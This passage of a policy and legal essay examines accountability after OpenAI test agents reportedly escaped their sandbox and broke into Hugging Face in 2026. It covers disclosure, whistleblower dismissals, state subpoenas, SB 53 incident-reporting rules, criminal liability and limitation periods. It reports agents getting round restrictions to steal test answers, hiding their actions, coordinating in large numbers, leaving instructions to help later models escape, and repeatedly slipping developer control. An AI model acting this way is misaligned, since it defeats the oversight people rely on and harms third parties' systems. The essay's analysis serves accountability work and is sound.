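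| Wiki edits | Outside researchers | 4 September | Weeks or months |
| Alleged resistance to a wider inquiry | Press, from insiders | 4 September | OpenAI denies part of the claim |
| Access to Australian government sites | Victim, after OpenAI's notices | 23 September | About five weeks |
| Number of organisations notified | Company review | 30 September | Varied by case |

The company reviews produced the most information, but usually after someone else had revealed an incident. OpenAI described the May warning signs only because it had to explain a break-in that Hugging Face had already announced.

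Victims could not always recognise what had happened to them. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security staff and AI tools, detected the intrusion within days. The Australian agencies depended on OpenAI to tell them, and a small organisation with an old website probably would too.

Journalists mainly published what researchers and insiders had found. Their reporting still mattered because employees who disagree with how their company investigates itself may have nobody but journalists to tell. In October, OpenAI's employees learned more about the risks of talking to outsiders.

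### Three dismissals

On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of that information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to protect.

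The three dismissed safety team members published a four-page letter on 8 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes its main points. In the letter, the three denied leaking concerns about Astra, a new OpenAI model, to the news site The Information, and denied any wrongdoing in their contacts with METR. They feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access, and wrote that the way OpenAI had dismissed them was making colleagues afraid to speak.

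They gave different accounts of why they had lost their jobs:

- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to her, OpenAI had given her the access for recruitment and had not removed it when she asked.
- Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety above the company's short-term interests. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

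OpenAI denied retaliating. It said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not disclosed the specific violations.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Reading an executive's email would be a good reason to dismiss someone unless they had permission. OpenAI's case would be more convincing if it had given its reasons in writing. But even if each dismissal was justified, other employees cannot easily tell which contacts with METR are safe, and the cautious ones will probably say less. In August a group of state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to protect employees from retaliation for reporting unlawful or harmful conduct.

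### Which disclosures does the law protect?

The three researchers probably do not qualify legally as whistleblowers. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at the research organisation LawAI, who explains that California law protects employees who report to the government, law enforcement or within their own company. It doesn't protect disclosures to the press or private groups, and Bullock thinks it probably shouldn't. He declined to judge the dismissals until more is known about what the researchers shared.

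California's general whistleblower law covers employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the law, so it offers little help if the conduct was dangerous but legal. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, partly fills this gap. It protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, even if the developer has broken no law. But the danger must arise from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

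SB 53 would probably not protect someone who reported only the wiki edits, because it would be hard to argue that the edits came close to that threshold. It might protect someone who reported that OpenAI could not control agents capable of breaking into other companies. An employee would have to judge whether the law covers reporting the evidence before risking a career to do so.

Federal law separately protects people who report suspected securities violations to the SEC. That protection could become useful as OpenAI prepares to sell shares to the public, but only for information that matters to investors.

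The law therefore makes it much safer for an employee with evidence to take it to the California attorney general than to METR or a journalist, although the attorney general may keep it confidential for years. The outside researchers who exposed the wiki had no job at OpenAI to lose, and the insiders who spoke to Reuters relied on anonymity rather than legal protection.

### Investigations that did not have to wait

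Several authorities opened inquiries in 2026 while the same president, governors and attorneys general were in office.

| Who asked | Date in 2026 | Action | Could it compel answers at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Democrats | 10 August | Letters with 23 questions | No |
| 15 state attorneys general | August | Joint letter | Not by letter |
| Alabama | 24 August | Subpoena | Yes |
| Federal Trade Commission | Reported 30 September | Inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Yes |
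| California | 1 October | Subpoena in an inquiry opened in September | Yes |
| Delaware | Reported 2 November | Subpoena | Yes |

A subpoena is an order to hand over documents or testify. The recipient can ask a court to narrow it but cannot ignore it.

The joint letter told OpenAI to preserve its documents and to stop the kind of tests that had led to the break-in until it could run them safely. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists the 15 states in the coalition. Fourteen had Republican attorneys general, and a Republican governor had appointed Alaska's. California and Delaware have Democratic attorneys general, so the inquiries came from both the president's party and the opposing one.

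Preserving documents matters because they can be destroyed, as when the Argentine officers and the Stasi burned files. A company that destroys records after receiving a demand to preserve them risks separate charges for doing so. The demand therefore protects evidence that a later investigator may need, even if the present one finds nothing.

Alabama's subpoena went further. The office of the Alabama Attorney General (2026) said it wanted to know whether OpenAI's failure to keep its products safe had broken the state's consumer-protection laws. The subpoena names six OpenAI entities and also covers their officers and board members, so the company can't avoid it by pointing to its complicated structure.

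The legal theory is questionable, because consumer-protection law mainly concerns how businesses treat customers, and the agents attacked another company. But an investigator needs only grounds for suspicion, so the subpoena could bring out important documents even if Alabama never wins a case.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 1 October. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that Bonta wants more information about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. He said that developers who fail to prevent cyberattacks by their models "can and should be held legally accountable", but did not say that OpenAI had broken the law.

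Delaware joined in the autumn, serving its subpoena a year after it approved OpenAI's restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). The approval followed a review that lasted more than a year (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*). According to Mondaq, OpenAI had promised, among other things, that its business would put public safety and security above shareholders' interests. Delaware can now ask whether the company kept that promise, a more specific question than Alabama's.

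At the end of September, the press reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, was investigating AI developers' safety practices. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that OpenAI's management needed to take responsibility for the hacks. The administration's good relations with much of the AI industry did not prevent the FTC inquiry.

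No authority appears to have published findings by early December, only one or two months after California and Delaware sent their subpoenas. The inquiries have therefore added very little so far to what the public knows.

An inquiry can also end when a new official takes over. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, must leave office in January 2027 because of term limits, and his successor will decide whether to continue the inquiry.

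### Congress: the power existed but the minority could not use it

Members of Congress had a harder time getting answers. On 10 August, Greg Casar and other House Democrats sent the companies letters with 23 questions and asked for answers within two weeks. One question was whether a model had left instructions to help a later model escape its constraints. They also asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to call the chief executives of the largest AI companies to testify under oath.

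The Democrats were in the minority, so they could not call a hearing or issue a subpoena. Johnson and the Republican committee chairs controlled both (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Johnson had met Altman in June and called the meeting very productive.

Altman could not be made to answer the letter. Fortune (2026) reports that in September the New York state legislator Alex Bores, who was campaigning for tighter regulation, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union. This was a question, not a finding, but Congress and the EU did have different powers. EU law has required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce this since August 2026.

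Democrats won both houses in November and will gain subpoena power when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers say they will investigate. Many of the most recent statements concern Nvidia, so the Hugging Face break-in will have to compete with it for lawmakers' time.

This is the only investigation that clearly had to wait for a change in who held power, because the election will give Congress's existing legal authority to people who want to use it. Congress already had that authority in August, and Republican committees could have summoned Altman at any time. Some of them did question Nvidia's Jensen Huang before the new Congress met.

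The new majority will still face limits. If a witness defies a subpoena, either house can vote to hold the witness in contempt, but the Justice Department, which will still answer to President Trump, decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but that can take years. Congress cannot convict anyone of wrongdoing that the hearings uncover.

### A change of government can remove a duty to report

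New authorities do not always demand more information. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than nearly every model of the time had used. In 2024 officials proposed requiring these reports every quarter, but they never completed the rule.

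Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so federal officials had lost a regular source of information before the incidents of 2026. The order might not have revealed those incidents, because it required developers to report test results and security measures rather than every incident. But reports on OpenAI's tests would have given officials a chance to ask whether any agents had escaped.

The duty was easy to remove because it rested on a president's order, which the next president could cancel without a vote in Congress. A statute would probably have lasted longer, but statutes can also change quickly when powerful enough people resist them, as Argentina's amnesty laws show. The AI industry's power comes from its money and from a government that wants it to stay ahead of China, not from troops.

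### What the White House accord adds

In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. They agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that they must do both by 31 December and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January.

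The biggest weakness in the present system is that a developer holds most of the evidence about its own tests, and outside auditors could help with this. An auditor reading OpenAI's security records in June might have asked why the company was continuing a test after an alert. How much auditors help will depend on what they are allowed to see, whether they choose what to examine, and whether they can report a problem to anyone other than the company.

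The accord is not binding, so it does not firmly settle these points. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, acknowledged that companies would have to make the commitments more specific. Duball also cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated a draft before the president met the companies. Companies that help write their own rules have an interest in keeping them manageable.

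METR's experience suggests how outside audits could go wrong. OpenAI invited METR in, limited its access to six days and later dismissed the employee who had been its technical contact. Nobody has shown that OpenAI dismissed him for helping METR, but an auditor that depends on a company for access and payment has a reason to avoid conflict with it, as Arthur Andersen did when it audited Enron.

The accord could still have some legal effect. If a company publicly promises independent audits and then prevents them, a regulator might treat the promise as deceptive. This would enforce the safety commitment indirectly, and only if someone found out that the company had broken it.

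### Which stages had to wait?

Neither the exposure of these incidents nor the state and FTC investigations required a change of leadership, ownership or government. A congressional investigation led by Democrats had to wait for an election, although the Republican majority could have opened its own earlier. By early December, no court or regulator had punished a developer over the incidents. Investigations of large companies often take years, so it is too early to blame the delay on who is in power.

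In each incident that came out, agents had reached somebody else's systems, where a victim or a researcher could find traces. Even the internal warning signs became public only because OpenAI had to explain what happened at Hugging Face. If OpenAI's agents had damaged only its own computers, Hugging Face would have had nothing to report, and Von Arx and Slade Byrd would have had no public pages to find. The public could then have learned of the damage only from an employee willing to risk dismissal, or from an investigator who already knew what to ask for.

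## What could an AI developer be charged with later, and until when?

An investigator who obtains a developer's records still has to identify a law the developer broke. In the United States, running a dangerous test or ignoring an alert during one is usually not a crime if nobody gets hurt, but lying about the test afterwards can be a serious crime.

The case against Boeing shows the difference between charging a company with deception and charging it with unsafe conduct. Crashes of two 737 MAX airliners killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In January 2021 federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government, because two of its technical pilots had misled the aviation regulator about a flight-control system. They brought no charge over the system's design or the deaths. Boeing settled for about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation. Prosecutors later decided that Boeing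 had broken the settlement, and it agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The change of government in 2025 then led to a lighter outcome, with prosecutors agreeing that May to drop the case in return for further payments.

Unsafe conduct can itself be a crime if it kills someone. In 2020 the Californian power company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire started by one of its poorly maintained power lines. Criminal negligence was enough for the charge, even though nobody had meant to cause the fire. An AI developer whose carelessness led to deaths might face the same charge. None of OpenAI's 2026 incidents is known to have injured anyone.

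### The main laws

| Law | What the case must prove | Who can bring it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal wire fraud | A scheme to get money or property through important lies, with intent to defraud | Justice Department | 20 years in prison |
| Federal securities fraud | A deliberate, important falsehood or half-truth connected with trading securities | Justice Department; the SEC and investors in civil cases | 25 years in prison |
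| False statements to federal officials | A knowing lie, or hiding a fact that the law required someone to disclose | Justice Department | 5 years in prison |
| Destroying or falsifying records | Intent to obstruct a federal matter | Justice Department | 20 years in prison |
| California's unfair competition law | A business practice that is unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive | Attorney general and some local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation |
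| California's SB 53 | A false safety statement, an unreported incident, a missing document or a breach of the developer's own safety framework | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | An intentional or negligent breach of the duties on general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

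The prison terms apply to individuals. For most federal felonies, a convicted company can be fined up to $500,000, twice its gain, or twice its victims' losses, whichever is greatest.

The wire fraud law protects only money and property. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 that depriving people of information they would have wanted is not enough to convict. A developer that lies about a safety test to investors or paying customers could be guilty, but probably not if it tells the same lie in a blog post and gains no money from it. In 2022 a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos, of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, although the unreliable tests put patients at far more risk than investors.

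Securities law has a similar gap. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over an omission unless it made something the company said misleading. A developer that says nothing about containment is therefore safer from such suits than one that praises its containment and leaves out the failures.

The law on false statements covers lies to federal officials but not to state officials. It covers lies to Congress only in administrative matters and in inquiries that a committee or office of Congress has authorised. A false answer to the letters that House Democrats sent in August 2026 might not have been an offence, because no committee had authorised them, but the same answer to a committee in 2027 could be.

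Obstruction is the charge that best fits a cover-up, and Uber's hidden data breach is the clearest precedent. When hackers stole Uber's data in November 2016, the FTC was already investigating an earlier breach, and Joe Sullivan, the security chief, had testified to the agency days before. He hid the new breach from the FTC and arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and have them sign non-disclosure agreements. Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, fired Sullivan and later testified against him. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony, not of having weak security, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation.

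The law against destroying records applies even before an investigation opens, if the person intends to obstruct one they foresee. Anyone at an AI developer who deletes test logs to keep them from the FTC risks far more prison time than they would probably have faced for what the logs showed.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

State consumer law has much smaller penalties per violation, but it is easier to use because prosecutors do not have to prove intent. California has already used it. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November.

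California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* has two legal bases. Under the unfair competition law, it alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models in secure, closely watched environments while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. Bonta also argues that the tests are a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights the whole public shares. A court could order OpenAI to remove the danger under that second claim.

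Bonta says that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If he is right, a state inquiry uncovered something important while the same managers were still in charge. He also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations.

The $2,500 cap applies to each violation, and a court can count every deceptive communication separately, so the total can be large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. The state's false-advertising law has the same cap. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17536* shows that the attorney general, district attorneys, county counsel and city attorneys can all enforce that law, so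 a developer can't remove the risk by winning over one official.

### What the AI laws add

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. An executive who publishes a policy and privately tells staff to ignore it therefore exposes the company to a civil penalty, even if nobody loses money.

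SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which is less than the cost of two days of OpenAI's search through its own records. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can face it. The caption of Bonta's complaint does not mention SB 53, but the law may still play a part because an unfair competition claim can rest on breaches of other laws.

Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about risks for later policy, which may be why its penalties are light. The law could also help a later investigator directly, because a developer that publishes a required document with redactions must keep the full version for five years.

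Enforcement of SB 53 has been slow. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (Fortune, 2026). The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law. No penalty under the law appears to have followed by early December.

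New York's RAISE Act was tougher when legislators passed it in 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after reaching a deal to change it, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's SB 53. One big difference, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), is that New York requires developers to report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

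The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives victims no right to sue under it, but it requires large developers to register their owners and update the entry whenever a model changes hands. A privately held company must also name anyone who held a stake of 5% or more in the previous five years. After a sale, New York could therefore see who owned the developer when an incident happened.

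The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does a similar law in Illinois, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither law covers the incidents of 2026. The state laws may not last, because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge those they consider too burdensome.

The EU's penalties are the largest. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the underlying rules or for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information, even if the company was only negligent.

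### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether the three state laws required a report. They treated all three as relevant examples, although only California's was in force. Each defines a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this causes death or injury;
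- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three definitions require actual harm of a scale or kind that did not occur, so only the last could apply, and it has several conditions.

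Arnold and Llerena thought that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since they got round its restrictions to steal the answers to a test. But the agents may have used every means available without trying to hide anything. The exclusion for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion as covering the test, but that description reads the exclusion more broadly than its text supports.

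The hardest condition to meet was the higher catastrophic risk. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the laws arguably did not require a report. California agreed that the break-in fell below SB 53's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

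Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before OpenAI published its technical report. Slabe, writing afterward, describes agents that tried to hide what they had done, and cites METR and Redwood's finding that about 700 agents took part in the attack. This evidence makes deception easier to argue, but it doesn't settle whether the risk was catastrophic. On the same reading, OpenAI could lose control of its agents more than 80 times without having to report any of the incidents, provided nobody was hurt.

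The definition is also circular in practice. Officials would need a detailed account of an incident to judge whether it involved deception and a higher risk, but they get a report only if it did. Even then, the report has to include little more than a date, a reason and a short description. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of anything that reveals unexpected abilities or failed safeguards, and give agencies the power to ask for details.

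### Why a company is hard to convict for what its models do

American courts generally hold a company guilty if an employee committed a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule can apply to a false statement, because a person wrote or approved it. The rule is hard to apply to the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents were not employees. The federal computer crime law also requires that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the break-in.

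Prosecutors could try to combine what different employees knew. One team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages, and other staff had seen the alert in June. In 1987 a federal appeals court allowed jurors to do this in a case about cash transactions that the Bank of New England had failed to report. The method can show that a company knew certain facts, but it is much less convincing as proof of an intention that no single person had. Other courts have been wary of it.

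The victim may not want a prosecution either. Hugging Face became OpenAI's partner in repairing the damage and did not sue. Slabe considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. In Argentina, by contrast, relatives of the disappeared kept cases going for decades.

### Treating an AI as an employee

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes that if a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the law should treat the system's acts as the company's own, much as it already does with employees' acts. Prosecutors could then charge the company with any existing crime.

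Slabe calls this elegant but raises three objections. First, a careful company would be as guilty as a careless one, because the quality of its safeguards would not count. Second, most crimes require a state of mind. Diamantis would infer it from a pattern of harmful conduct, which may be difficult and expensive to prove. Third, prosecutors would have to fit a machine's behaviour into criminal definitions written for people.

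The objection about safeguards is weaker than it seems. When a human employee commits a crime, American law already ignores the company's precautions when deciding liability, though prosecutors consider them when deciding whether to charge. It is not obvious why this would be tolerable for bribery but not for AI. The
difficulty of proving a state of mind is a more serious problem, because a single break-in does not establish a pattern, and courts should not have to wait until a developer has caused several before they can act.

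### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe's own proposal avoids the question of what the AI intended. It borrows from a British law under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove two things:

1. An AI system caused harm above a threshold set by the law.
2. The defendant developed the system and put it to use, whether publicly or only inside the company.

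The company could then escape conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

In the Hugging Face case, prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI's agents did enough damage to support the charge. OpenAI would then have to justify its precautions and its decision to continue testing after the June alert. Because OpenAI would have to prove that it took care, it would gain little by destroying its records.

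Slabe finds support in older American law. In 1943 and 1975, the Supreme Court upheld convictions of company officers for violations committed by their staff, though an officer could plead that he had been powerless to prevent them. Congress has also made it a crime for a bank to wilfully run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme, and TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024 centred on this failure.

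Defendants charged under the proposal would argue that the state should have to prove carelessness, as it must for most serious crimes. The term "reasonable precautions" also means little in a field without settled standards, so juries might judge a developer by what its rivals happened to do. The threshold is a bigger problem for hidden conduct, because an agent that escaped and damaged nothing would fall below it. The offence also does not punish a company for keeping quiet. Slabe concedes that such offences seldom lead to convictions, but hopes they would change how companies behave.

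The scholar Gabriel Weil thinks developers should pay for any harm their systems cause, however careful they were. Slabe is sympathetic to this rule for compensation but not for criminal guilt, because convicting companies that did everything right would make a conviction less of a condemnation.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a narrower bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to register, publish a safety framework, undergo annual outside audits and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

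The commerce secretary could also restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Rep. Trahan's office (2026), disobeying such an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime. PolicyRisk's summary puts the maximum prison term at ten years. A developer that hid an incident would face these penalties only if it also broke an order. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own new obligations on catastrophic risk.

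LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action beyond the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

### A new crime covers only later conduct

The US Constitution bars both Congress and the states from imposing retroactive punishment, and American courts have nothing like Radbruch's formula that would allow an exception. If Congress adopted Slabe's offence in 2029, prosecutors could not apply it to the break-in of July 2026.

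A court instead of a legislature could adopt Diamantis's rule, but that would not easily avoid the ban on retroactive criminal laws. The Supreme Court held in 1964 that judges may not apply an unforeseeable new reading of a criminal law to past conduct. The first developer charged under the rule would surely argue that the rule was such a reading.

Civil liability can reach further back. The 1980 Superfund law made companies pay to clean up toxic waste they had dumped years earlier, even where the dumping had been legal. Courts upheld the law. Congress could similarly make AI developers pay for damage from past incidents. It would have to state clearly that the law was retroactive, and a court might strike down a payment that was really a punishment.

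### Presidential pardons

A president can pardon federal crimes before anyone brings charges, as Gerald Ford did for Richard Nixon in 1974, and can pardon companies as well as people. In March 2025 President Trump pardoned the company behind the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, which a court had fined $100 million two months earlier. He also pardoned Trevor Milton, whom a jury had convicted of lying to investors about his company Nikola's electric trucks.

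A pardon issued in a president's last days would resemble the amnesty that Argentina's officers decreed before handing over power, because those leaving office would decide whom their successors could prosecute. Within its limits, a pardon is stronger protection than that amnesty, because a new US president cannot take back a predecessor's valid pardon, while Alfonsín's Congress could annul the officers' amnesty.

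A presidential pardon cannot cover future crimes, and it covers only offences against the United States, so state prosecutors can still bring charges under state law. In 2019 the Supreme Court reaffirmed that the federal government and a state may each prosecute the same act. New York's attorney general can prosecute securities fraud under the state's Martin Act, and does not have to prove intent to deceive in civil cases under that law. A pardon also would not end California's suit against OpenAI.

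### How long do prosecutors have?

Most federal crimes have a five-year limitation period. Suppose a chief executive told investors in March 2026 that a model had passed a containment test, knowing it had failed. Prosecutors could charge wire fraud until March 2031. An administration that took office in January 2029 would have about 26 months to bring charges, while one that took office in January 2033 would be almost two years too late.

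Even 26 months is a fairly short time in which to bring charges. Prosecutors charged Holmes about 32 months after *The Wall Street Journal* first questioned Theranos's technology, and Sullivan almost four years after the hack. An administration in 2029 would have a much better chance of bringing charges in time if state investigators had already secured the records.

Hiding a federal crime does not normally pause the time limit for charging it. The Supreme Court decided in 1957 that a conspiracy does not continue just because its members keep covering it up, so American courts are much less favorable to prosecutors than the Chilean judges who treated unsolved kidnappings as continuing crimes. But a cover-up often requires new lies, which can be charged separately. If the chief executive repeated the claim to new investors in March 2029, prosecutors would have until March 2034 to charge that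 second fraud.

In many civil cases and some state criminal cases, the limitations period starts only when someone discovers the fraud or should have discovered it. The table uses June 2032 as the assumed earliest date when anyone could have discovered the false statement of March 2026.

| Case | Time limit | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty under SB 53 | Probably 1 year from the statement | March 2027 |
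| Federal wire fraud | 5 years from the statement | March 2031 |
| SEC civil penalty | 5 years from the statement | March 2031 |
| Investors' suit under the main federal anti-fraud rule | 2 years from discovery, but at most 5 from the statement | March 2031 |
| Federal criminal securities fraud | 6 years from the statement | March 2032 |
| Private fraud suit in California | 3 years from discovery | June 2035 |
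| SEC claim for illegal profits | 10 years from the statement | March 2036 |
| Felony fraud prosecution in California | 4 years from discovery | June 2036 |

SB 53 sets no deadline for the attorney general to sue, so California's general one-year limit for penalties owed to the state may apply. If it does, the attorney general could lose the claim long before anyone learns of the developer's lie, though the state's unfair competition law allows four years for claims under it.

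If the conduct stayed hidden until June 2032, every federal criminal charge in the example would have expired, but California prosecutors would still have four years to charge the chief executive. Once the facts are out, victims have to sue quickly. A jury decided that Musk had sued OpenAI too late because he had known enough to sue by 2021.

A public nuisance claim can cover even older conduct, because under California law the passage of time does not make a public nuisance lawful. In 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305 million to California cities and counties over lead paint that they or their predecessors had promoted in the first half of the twentieth century. The danger must still exist, as it does with lead paint on old walls, so an escaped agent that was shut down in 2026 probably would not qualify.

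Companies under investigation sometimes agree to pause the limitations period, usually because they want time to negotiate instead of facing immediate charges. Congress can also lengthen a period that has not yet run out. In 2022 it gave prosecutors ten years instead of five to charge fraud involving pandemic loans to businesses. It could also extend the period for false statements about AI safety, but for a lie told in March 2026 it would have to act by March 2031. Until January 2029 such a law would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

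## Does the prospect of a later reckoning restrain those in charge?

An executive who lies about a safety test in 2026 may not face charges until the 2030s, if ever. The prospect of charges could still do some good before any trial by discouraging the lie. But it also gives someone who has already lied a reason to keep control of the company and get rid of the evidence. Political scientists have found signs of both reactions among governments.

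### Do trials reduce later abuse?

In the best-known test, *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries*, Kim and Sikkink (2010) asked whether countries that prosecuted state agents went on to commit fewer abuses. They studied 100 countries that had become more democratic, emerged from civil war or become new states, 48 of which held at least one prosecution between 1980 and 2004. They measured repression on a scale from 0 to 8 that combines torture, summary killings, disappearances and political imprisonment.

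The effects are modest. An earlier draft, in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), controls for democracy, wealth, war and the previous year's repression. Starting prosecutions was associated with an immediate fall of 0.16 points in the repression score and a fall of about 0.32 after five years. A country with 20 years of prosecutions could expect a long-term fall of about 0.78 points compared with a country that had none. The draft calls this significant because moving from the worst autocracy to the best democracy lowers the score by 1.12. That comparison probably overstates the relative effect of prosecutions, since the 1.12 appears to be an immediate effect and the 0.78 a long-term one.

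Fear of prison cannot be the whole explanation, because truth commissions punish nobody and were still associated with a long-term fall of 0.43 points. Kim and Sikkink think that publicity and shame also matter. In *How Do Human Rights Prosecutions Improve Human Rights After Transition?* (2013), they studied 78 countries that became democracies between 1980 and 2009 and found less torture even after prosecutions that ended in acquittal. Defendants who are acquitted still have to pay lawyers and sit through a trial, and they lose some standing. Trials of senior officials were also associated with fewer killings.

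Dancy and colleagues counted individual trials after 111 transitions to democracy. On a similar scale of 0 to 8, ten prosecutions were associated with an improvement of about 0.3 points, and ten guilty verdicts with an improvement of about 0.6. By comparison, the outbreak of a civil war was associated with a drop of about 1.4 points. They also found no sign that prosecutions led to more mass killing in the short term, a result critics of trials had feared.

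Amnesties had no clear effect on torture and killing in that study, but each was associated with a gain of about 0.14 points in civil and political rights such as free speech. A government that has reassured its old enemies may have less reason to restrict the opposition. In the TJET team's newer results, however, summarised for Open Global Rights, amnesties neither improve human rights protection nor promote participatory democracy. The case that amnesties help democracy therefore looks fragile.

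### Countries that hold trials are different

A country able to try its generals probably has fairly independent judges, a weakened army and active human rights groups. Any of these could reduce torture even without trials. But worse abuses also create more demand for trials, which can make trials look less effective than they are.

Dancy and colleagues tried to correct for this by following changes within each country after its transition, rather than only comparing countries. They also gave more weight to comparisons between countries that were alike in their past abuses, the way the old regime ended, the independence of their judges and the number of prosecutions in their region. A missing factor would have to be several times as influential as those in the model to cancel the result. This is reassuring, but an army may still have lost power in the same years as the trials began, and its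 weakness may have caused both the trials and the improvement.

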